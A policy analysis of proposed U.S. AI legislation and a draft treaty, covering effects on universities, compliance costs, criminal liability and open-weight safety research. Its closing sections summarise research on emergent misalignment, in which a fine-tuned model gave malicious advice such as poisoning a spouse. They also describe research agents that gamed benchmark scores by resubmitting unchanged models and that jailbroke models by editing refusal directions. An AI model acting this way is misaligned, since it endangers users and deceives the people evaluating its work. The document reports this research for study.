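The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Every developer above 10^26 operations must produce transparency and incident reports. Most of the transparency report simply describes the model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. The report must also cover risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, but developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework. A non-profit in that tier could write an honest report in a few days, but officials might learn little from it.

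The U.S. House of Representatives text requires large developers to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also register, disclose their main owners and pay a fee. A developer counts as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

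The top tier starts above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in spending, and probably includes about five companies. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that developers could choose their own verifier. That gives them a reason to pick a lenient one, although the department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved proved unsafe.

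The table applies the bills to five hypothetical developers, at the computing prices used earlier.

| Developer | S. 5493 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit lab, 5 × 10^24 operations ($7 million) | Outside the pause | No duties | No duties |
| University consortium, 1.5 × 10^25 ($21 million) | Pause, then charter and approvals | No duties | No duties |
| National public project, 1.5 × 10^26 ($210 million) | Pause, then charter and approvals | Federal evaluation | Transparency and incident reports |
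| Start-up, 1.5 × 10^26, with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years | Pause, then charter and approvals | Federal evaluation | The same reports, plus framework, audit and registration |
| Leading company, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Pause, then charter and approvals | Federal evaluation | All of the above, plus a licensed verifier |

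The spending test provides nearly all of the bill's protection for universities. The revenue test counts everything a developer takes in, and any large research university collects more than $50 million in three years from tuition, grants and hospitals. The University of California would exceed even the $5 billion threshold. But no university comes close to spending $1 billion on AI development in three years. Members of a consortium don't control one another, so the bill would probably not add their spending together.

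Non-profit labs are in a similar position. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Allen Institute project to build open models for science. That is among the largest sums ever given for such work, but it would barely pay for one training run at 10^26 operations.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have treated universities worse. Its main duties applied to developers that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and built highly capable models. The law firm McGuireWoods expected the draft to affect only a few leading companies (*The Great American AI Act*, 2026). But a university with revenue above the threshold might have been put in the same category as OpenAI if it trained one such model, while a start-up with billions from investors and no sales would have had almost no obligations.

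The introduced bill only partly fixes the second problem. The start-up would now have to publish transparency reports, but without revenue it would never count as a "large" developer, however much it spent. Congress could change the test so that either high revenue or high spending made a developer "large", but then almost any research university that trained a frontier model would need the annual audit. A test based on spending alone would solve both problems.

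The bill's sponsors say they want to spare small developers. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a cosponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill covers "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". To that end, the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but never lower them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the thresholds should reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If cheaper training let a smaller developer create such a risk, officials would need a new act of Congress to cover that developer.

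The FRONTIER Act's new office would start with a heavy workload. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, its duties include licensing verifiers, collecting fees and reviewing every incident and risk report, and the required rules and reporting systems are all due within 180 days. If the office fell behind, the top companies would get more time, because they don't need a verifier until a year after the office has licensed one that can take clients. Under S. 5493, the same delay would hold up everyone's work.

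### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on the size of the project, because an auditor always has to learn the rules, read the developer's policies and interview its staff. A $1 million audit would be 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion programme but about 7% of the cost of a $14 million training run.

Ordinary financial audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than they cost large companies. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the median American public company worth $75 million or less had paid 1.14% of its revenue in audit fees in 2004. For companies worth more than $1 billion, the median was 0.13%.

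The FRONTIER Act would require audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years, so it would never impose the 7% burden. For a developer just over that threshold, a $1 million audit would be about 0.3% of a year's spending. A small project could face the 7% burden under S. 5493 if the new department made an outside audit a condition of the charter.

Estimates of compliance costs are scarce, and most concern other kinds of AI. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues looked at the draft AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be roughly 1.5% to 3% of the cost of a $14 million training run.

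Critics used the study to argue that the act would crush small firms. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, warned in 2021 that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Renda and two colleagues replied that such figures assumed a company was starting from nothing, and that many companies already had much of what the law required. University labs are more likely than established software companies to be starting from nothing.

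New York's RAISE Act is a closer match, because it covers frontier models. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, used several language models to estimate how much work the bill would have created without the governor's amendments. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $150 an hour, that is about $160,000 to $420,000, or less than half a percent of the $100 million in computing costs at which the bill's duties began. Language models are a weak source for these estimates, but the cost would have to be ten times higher to be a serious burden at that scale. Legislative analysts estimated what California's SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers.

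Neither set of figures covers advanced safety testing. A laboratory trial like the one with novices described earlier would cost far more than a compliance officer. The figures also leave out the cost of delay, which for the consortium would be $15 million, many times higher than any of these estimates.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

Economists have measured how a different technology law, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected small producers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the privacy law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps arriving each quarter fell by half.

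Many of the apps that left had few users, so the exits alone might not have mattered much. The paper's greater concern is the apps that nobody launched. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so when half as many appear, some of the missing ones would have become popular. The paper models how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, and estimates that the law reduced the long-run benefit to consumers by about a third. It does not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

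The study had no clean comparison group, because the GDPR applied to every app that handled Europeans' data and took effect across Europe on the same day. Some of the app exits may also reflect changes Google was making to its own store rules in those years.

The study is a much closer analogy for some of the AI bills than for others. The GDPR had no size threshold that would have exempted a typical app developer. The precursor ban in S. 5493 also appears to have no minimum size, so it might discourage small projects in the same way. That could hurt universities, which depend on trying many ideas whose value nobody can predict. The FRONTIER Act would not apply to the equivalent of a small app developer.

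### Whether large labs gain from licensing

Critics of licensing often say that large companies want it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by making it harder for competitors to enter. An AI licence could work like that. OpenAI and Google can afford the lawyers and testers, and they would face less competition if universities and start-ups gave up.

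The best evidence for this charge is from 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI. But OpenAI wrote the same month that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. By May 2025, Altman had largely reversed his position, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

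The companies have opposed some bills and supported others. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it applied only to very expensive models and would have burdened their smaller rivals less. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The following year it endorsed SB 53, a milder transparency law. The industry objected when the Great American AI Act proposed licensed auditors for frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This suggests that the companies did not want audits as a barrier to competitors.

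By September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were calling for more government oversight, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Bernie Sanders's Senate office presents S. 5493 as a way to enforce promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their safeguards fell behind.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also insist on continuing to build smarter AI. A limit that high would restrict neither universities nor OpenAI's present models, so complying would cost the company little at first.

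On this record, the companies have mostly favoured rules they could already meet and opposed rules that would let outsiders judge or block a release. This is self-interested, but it is weak evidence that they plan to shut out universities, which pose little commercial threat. Open labs that undercut the companies' prices are a more plausible target, and the dispute over distillation gives those labs more reason for suspicion than the licensing bills do.

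A law can still help large companies that fought it. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% after the GDPR took effect. Small vendors lost the most, and the market became 17% more concentrated, although Google, the biggest vendor, had not asked for the law. Drafters who want to protect small labs should therefore consider who can comply with a rule, regardless of what companies say about it.

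### How a cap could help smaller labs catch up

A limit on the largest runs could have the opposite effect. Suppose a company can afford 10^27 operations and a university consortium 10^24, a gap of a thousand to one. If nobody may train above 10^25, the gap in new runs shrinks to ten to one. With about $14 million, the consortium could then train as large a model as OpenAI legally could, which no research grant could make possible without a cap.

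More efficient methods would help the smaller labs further. If efficiency triples each year, as discussed earlier, a run just under 10^25 would match a present-day 10^26 model in about two years and a present-day 10^27 model in about four. A long pause would therefore let the smaller labs catch up to where the leaders had stopped.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a global scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. AI Futures Project regards that as a good outcome, partly because it fears a permanent concentration of power if one company gets far ahead.

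The scenario depends on the public research. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, and a cap on compute would give them more reason to, since better methods would be one of the few advantages left. They could also use the money they no longer spent on compute to buy expert-written training data and pay higher salaries, which universities can't match. A cap would therefore narrow the gap in compute between companies and universities, but it might not narrow the gap in results as much.

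Much also depends on whether companies could keep selling models that already exceed the cap. If they could, they would earn money during the pause from products that newcomers could not legally match in scale. If they had to withdraw the models, the gap between them and newcomers would close sooner, but researchers who use those models would lose access to them.

S. 5493 could therefore help smaller labs for a while and then hurt them. Labs working below 10^25 could gain on the leaders during the pause. When it ended, the first charters would probably go to companies whose lawyers had prepared for years, and those companies could resume much larger runs while the consortium waited for its charter. The department could prevent this by reserving reviewers for non-profit applicants or by setting a firm deadline for every decision. A lasting cap with no licences above it would preserve the smaller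 labs' gains, but it would also stop the consortium at 10^25.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to help smaller labs catch up because it has no cap. The leading labs could keep scaling up as long as they passed their assessments, and the cost of a verifier is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion in three years. Smaller labs would avoid nearly all the paperwork but would keep falling behind in compute, as they do now.

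## Criminal liability, funding and publication in universities

Fees, audits and delays cost organisations money, but individuals could also go to prison under S. 5493, the superintelligence ban. Cappelletti reports a maximum sentence of 20 years "in some cases", so the maximum is presumably lower for other violations.

In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar compared these penalties to those for nuclear weapons. Federal law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons programme, but prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully or knowingly. Under S. 5493, prosecutors could also convict someone who acted recklessly, as Reason points out.

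### What each verb would cover

The summary barred anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to Reason, the introduced bill also forbids possessing or funding systems with even one precursor characteristic, and it counts internal use as deployment. A university therefore couldn't avoid the ban by keeping a model inside one laboratory.

| Person or body | Conduct | Verb | Main doubt |
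|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Gives a downloaded model the tools to run experiments | Develop | Whether adding tools creates a new system |
| Student | Runs the result for the rest of the group | Deploy | Whether the student knew of the trait |
| Grant agency | Pays for the project before the system exists | Fund | Whether a federal agency is a "person" |
| University computing centre | Stores the weights on a server | Possess | Whether an idle file "displays" a trait |

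A language model alone can suggest an experiment but can't run one. Once the professor connects it to a programming environment and a cluster, the combination may be able to automate AI research, which is the first trait on the list. If a court treated the combination as a new system, she would be its developer, even if she never changed the model's weights. So would many master's students whose projects consist of giving tools to an existing model.

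Grant officers decide before there is anything to test, so they would have to judge from a proposal whether the finished system might show a banned trait. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the government, which might protect the National Science Foundation unless the bill defines the word differently. A private foundation would have no such protection, and neither would a cloud company that gives a university free computing time, if a court counted the gift as funding. Foundations can easily move their money to safer subjects, so a ban on funding could end projects even if no one is prosecuted.

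A ban on possession would affect a university's ordinary operations most. In federal criminal law, people can possess something they have never touched if they know about it and have the power and intention to control it. This could apply to the professor, the student who downloaded the weights and the administrator who runs the server. Popular tools for downloading models keep a copy in a hidden folder, and routine backups make more, so a department may hold copies that nobody remembers. People who have forgotten a file are not reckless about it, but a university that received a notice about a particular model would have to search for every copy.

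A court may reject the computing centre's best defence, which is that a stored file displays no trait until someone runs it. People who run a model are already deploying it, so this reading would make the ban on possession almost redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word in a statute redundant.

### Recklessness and what a researcher knows

Criminal lawyers usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent, which apparently would not be enough for a conviction under S. 5493.

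Suppose a student fine-tunes a small model on computer code and accidentally makes it better at hacking. He has a good defence if he never considered that this could happen. His professor's defence is weaker if she has read a published test in which the same model broke into computers. She would have to argue that the risk was small or that the research justified it. The word "unjustifiable" lets a jury weigh the value of defensive research against the danger, but only after prosecutors have brought a case.

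This standard gives researchers a reason not to test their models. Those who test most carefully know most about the risks, and a memo recording a worrying result would be evidence against them if they continued. A group that never ran the test would know of fewer risks to disregard. Courts partly address this by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but ordinary lack of curiosity doesn't count as deliberate avoidance.

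The sponsors' summary also covered attempts. Since the crime of attempt generally requires intent, a failed student project would count as an attempt only if the student had meant to build a banned system.

Few academics would receive 20 years, because federal judges usually sentence first offenders to far less than the maximum. But a high maximum still pressures defendants to plead guilty, and a university's lawyers would consider it when deciding whether to approve a project.

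### Weights that universities already hold

Reason describes a ban that applies to every person, and mentions no exemption for research or for weights downloaded before the law took effect. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for an act that was legal when they did it, but keeping a file after the effective date would be a new act. Lawmakers can include a grace period to give people time to comply. In December 2018, when the federal government banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire much faster, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

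The law on biological weapons includes a research exemption. Knowingly possessing a dangerous biological agent is a crime unless "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the type and amount. The law against possessing sexual abuse images of children has no such general exemption. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford investigated whether such images were in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of pictures that developers used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints and relied on a Canadian child-protection organisation to confirm the matches. The dataset's publisher then withdrew it.

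Researchers can study forbidden material without an exemption if someone else is authorized to handle it and the researchers can learn what they need without holding it. This wouldn't work for much of the research on neural networks, such as interpretability research, which requires working with the weights themselves.

Like S. 5493, an earlier bill could make downloading a model a crime. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would bar Americans from advancing AI capabilities within China. It would also ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Critics soon pointed out that importing could include downloading DeepSeek's weights. Hawley's bill would at least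 require wilfulness for a prison sentence, and researchers can usually tell where a model comes from more easily than whether it has a dangerous trait.

### Restricting research itself

The MIRI draft treaty would also control research that needs little computing power. Member countries would prohibit work that makes advanced AI easier to build, such as more efficient training algorithms, methods for spreading training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. Because inspectors can't track this research by counting chips, they would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations.

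Such a rule could stop work like FlashAttention, a method published in 2022 by Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues. It reorganises how a chip moves data while computing attention, the operation in which a language model relates each word to the others. The result is the same, but the chip spends less time waiting for memory, and Dao's group trained GPT-2, an older language model, up to three times as fast. Companies and universities soon adopted the method. Under the MIRI draft, Dao probably couldn't have legally done or published this work.

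The case for restricting research on more efficient algorithms is that nobody can withdraw a published idea, and every gain in efficiency weakens a fixed compute threshold. But the same advances let universities run experiments that only companies could afford before, and a faster algorithm helps people model proteins as well as build chatbots. Banning one use while allowing the other would be very hard when the idea is still a few lines of mathematics.

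Another approach would make AI research secret instead of prohibiting it. The usual model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. Under it, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they work privately and have never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". People who disclose it with reason to believe it will harm the United States face up to ten years in prison, and those who intend the harm can get life.

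The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify AI mathematics, as an earlier government had classified parts of physics. His account is second-hand and hostile, and no such policy followed. In a March 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI made a narrower proposal, urging the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms. Reports on the six current proposals mention no born-secret rule, which would classify research from the moment it is created.

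Nuclear secrecy began when the US government already controlled most of the relevant knowledge. But the basic methods of modern AI come from public papers, so a born-secret rule could protect only new discoveries. Such a rule would also be nearly impossible to apply on an ordinary campus. More than half of the people who earn computer science doctorates in the United States are on temporary visas, and foreign citizens generally can't get security clearances. A professor with a promising idea might have to exclude most of her students from the discussion. MIT does its classified work at a laboratory off the main campus, and some universities refuse such work.

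Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave basic research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it where national security requires control. A government could classify much of machine learning and still comply with that policy.

### The First Amendment

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, because federal rules treated strong encryption as a munition. He sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled the following year that source code is speech. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm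 deadline for decisions and did not provide for effective court review.

*Bernstein v. United States* is weaker authority than defenders of open models sometimes assume. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003 without settling the main question. The panel had also relied on evidence that cryptographers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. It took no position on object code, the version of a program that machines run.

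Model weights are closer to object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers the way they would read a program. But researchers also study and modify weights, and share them as scientific results. Judges could reasonably accept either comparison.

Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court that followed *Corley* would ask whether a restriction on weights served a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Congress could probably meet that test with a restriction on models that help people make pathogens, but it would have more trouble defending a rule that also covered a poker program.

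*Governing AI R&D* (Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, 2025) considers how laws restricting AI development, release or research could survive legal challenges. It identifies the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as the main legal risks, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for them when drafting. Scher also helped write the MIRI treaty, which would need this kind of legal defence in an American court.

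The strength of the constitutional objection would depend on the activity. Training a model most resembles conduct, which governments routinely regulate. A research paper explaining how to train one is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech, so the MIRI draft's research controls would be hardest to defend when officials tried to stop a publication. Posting weights falls between the two. The government also has wide freedom to choose which research to fund, but S. 5493 would stop private donors from funding it as well.

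The born-secret rule has never been fully tested in court either. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the government can declare a private person's own ideas secret.

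Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, how closely they would examine a restriction on them, or whether the Constitution protects research before anyone publishes it. Judges often defer to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful advocacy. But that law applied only to people who knew whom they were helping. S. 5493 would punish recklessness about traits that are hard to define, so a defendant could also argue that the law was too vague to enforce. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether weights are speech.

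### Three earlier restrictions on science

After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people, Congress passed laws limiting who could possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories had to register, control access and track their stocks, and their staff had to pass security checks.

M. Beatriz Dias and colleagues (2010), writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, studied papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change. They compared these with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions, although they had expected it to. The number of papers and authors grew, and more organisations worked together. But the number of papers per million dollars of federal funding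 fell from about 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. More scientists also entered and left the field than before, a change that the researchers did not find for *Klebsiella*.

The security rules can't explain all of the extra cost. The National Institutes of Health's budget for biodefence research rose from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than $1.5 billion, and a field can rarely turn such a sudden increase into papers at the old rate. Some of the money also went into buildings and equipment. For AI, the growth in papers may be the less relevant result, because S. 5493 would bring criminal penalties without a comparable increase in research funding. The select agent rules also let approved scientists keep working with the pathogens, whereas the precursor ban has no reported equivalent for universities.

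The restriction on stem cell research worked through funding alone. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines, though many had to do that work without equipment bought with federal grants.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* by counting later papers that cited the field's founding work. They compared American and foreign citations before and after the policy, then made the same comparison in other areas of biology to remove influences that affected all American biology, such as a general rise in research budgets. American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the level they would have expected without the policy.

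Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American output then recovered, led by researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners. Non-federal money also helped later, including $3 billion that California's voters approved in 2004. The estimate depends on foreign research being a fair comparison. If other countries expanded their programmes because the United States had held back, the American loss would look larger than it was.

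If a bill only withdrew federal grants from certain AI projects, research might fall sharply and then recover at the richest universities, as stem cell research did. S. 5493 would also forbid private and state funding, which was the main way stem cell research recovered.

The third case involves experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects supported by the National Institutes of Health. Over the next three years, the agency made exceptions for at least 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after the government had set up a review process for the riskiest experiments.

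Some MERS researchers needed to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test treatments on them. This work technically fell within the pause, but it was hardly what most people feared. The exceptions suggest that officials, after looking more closely, thought nearly half of the stopped projects should continue. They don't show how much knowledge the pause kept researchers from gaining, because nobody compared the affected laboratories with a matched group that could carry on. Reviewing 21 projects one by one is also easier than reviewing thousands that use downloaded models.

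### Accepting the losses and trusting prosecutors

People who want AI research controlled can accept that controls do all of this harm and still argue that they are justified. In their view, if the select agent rules prevented even one attack, that would outweigh the loss of a few hundred papers, and publication counts don't measure prevented attacks. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist who worked with anthrax legally, sent the anthrax letters, though an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a research exemption based on credentials would not have stopped him.

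This argument is strong when officials can identify the danger. The select agent rules list particular organisms, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, which everyone agrees is deadly. The argument would also justify strict controls on a model that testers had found could guide someone through making a pathogen. It gives much less support to a ban on any system that automates part of AI research, because most of the projects covered would be harmless and nobody would know in advance which ones were dangerous.

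A second reply is that prosecutors have higher priorities than charging professors, and criminal cases over good-faith research are indeed rare. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. But that policy came 36 years after Congress passed the law, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

Investigators who look into a scientist's work may also find grounds for other charges. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in 2003 that 30 vials of bacteria were missing. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of most of the charges about plague but convicted him on 47 counts, mainly over money from research contracts, and he received a two-year sentence. Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in his work, was investigated for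 bioterrorism in 2004. Prosecutors instead charged him with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed the case after four years.

A few criminal cases can frighten many people who are never charged. Between 2018 and 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of the prosecutions failed. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% were avoiding new applications. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower, but even at half those rates, the scientists affected would far outnumber the people charged.

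Congress could reduce this fear by requiring prosecutors to prove that a researcher knew the system had a banned trait. Unlike a policy of restraint, that requirement would bind every future prosecutor. But it would also let a careless laboratory escape punishment for a serious accident. People who believe a single accident could cause human extinction therefore have a good reason to keep criminal liability for recklessness in the bill.

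## Safety research that depends on open models

Requiring proof that researchers knew what their models could do would protect most academics, but it would do little for safety researchers who study deception, hacking or automated research. They do know, and often chose their models for those capabilities. Many also work with open-weight models, so a bill meant to make AI safer could slow down safety research.

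### What researchers can do without the weights

Researchers can measure how often a model lies or a jailbreak works by sending it questions through a company's paid interface and reading its answers. Some companies will also fine-tune a model on examples customers upload. But customers generally can't see the model's internal activations, change the training method or examine partly trained versions.

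| Safety work | Access it usually needs |
|---|---|
| Testing answers for deception or bias | Ordinary interface |
| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | Interface, if the company offers fine-tuning |
| Reading or altering internal activations | Weights |
| Changing the training method, or stopping training at chosen points | Weights |
| Tracing a behaviour to documents the model learned from | Weights and training data |
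| Retraining without those documents | Training data and code |

CSET compared more than 250 papers that needed a model's weights with more than 130 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds. Five were impossible without weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals also mostly required weights. Prompting was the only kind that didn't, and researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else. CSET chose the first group of papers because they used weights, so the sample can't show how common such work is.

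A language model sorted 330 safety papers and posts, nearly all from 2019 to 2025, by the models they used. By this rough count, about 64% used both open and closed models, 26% used only open-weight ones, and 10% used only closed ones. Among the most cited, 72% used both. Safety researchers seem to want to run the same experiment on both kinds, and a law that removed either would hinder some of their work.

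Closed models can also become unavailable in the middle of a project. An outside researcher experimenting on Anthropic's new models would have had to stop when the June export controls took effect.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

One of the best-known safety findings of recent years began with a closed model. Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The examples never mentioned the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. It advised someone who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

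The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small set of questions that the researchers had picked to show the effect, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, which is the fairer figure. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment. It also appeared in open models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

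Discovering emergent misalignment didn't require GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI fine-tunes the model for paying customers, but explaining it did. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, could read the model's activations because they worked at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, and narrowed 2.1 million features to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. When they strengthened one, which they named the "toxic persona", the original GPT-4o misbehaved. When they weakened it in the misaligned versions, the bad behaviour subsided. They also found that further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

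Nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the work on GPT-4o's features, but Giordani, then at Princeton, could look for an explanation in an open model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: one without safety training, one with it, and one made misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code. The misaligned version was about as likely to produce a sample harmful answer as the version without safety training. Giordani concluded that the fine-tuning had worn away earlier training and let old behaviour return.

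One of OpenAI's results doesn't fit that theory well. Wang and colleagues produced just as much misalignment by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had less safety training to lose. The two groups studied different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Access to weights also affects how well outsiders can test a remedy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They saved a copy of each open model every five training steps and found that the models had usually learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of the coding skill. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate instead, which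 removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

### Agents that repair small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for remedies for ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure they picked a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, such as Gemma-2-2B for deception and Olmo-3-7B for social bias.

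Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. A monitor rejected methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers, and the evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

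For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The team also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write up an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

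The contest favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. The agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and the team excluded those attempts.

Much of this work depended on open weights. The agents changed the models' training methods as well as their training data. To jailbreak models, some agents edited the internal direction that controls refusals. Company interfaces generally don't allow this kind of access.

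A compute threshold would barely affect such an experiment unless the law also counted the compute used to train the original models. At the speeds assumed earlier, 30 minutes on one chip is about 7 × 10^17 operations. All 1,601 methods together would take about 10^21 operations, a tenth of the lower limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

The precursor ban in S. 5493 is a much bigger threat to this research. These agents choose a method, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next, so they are a clearer case of automated AI research than the network-design software described earlier. A university that repeated the study would be using a system with one listed trait, automated AI research, to remove another, deception, from a model too small to be dangerous.

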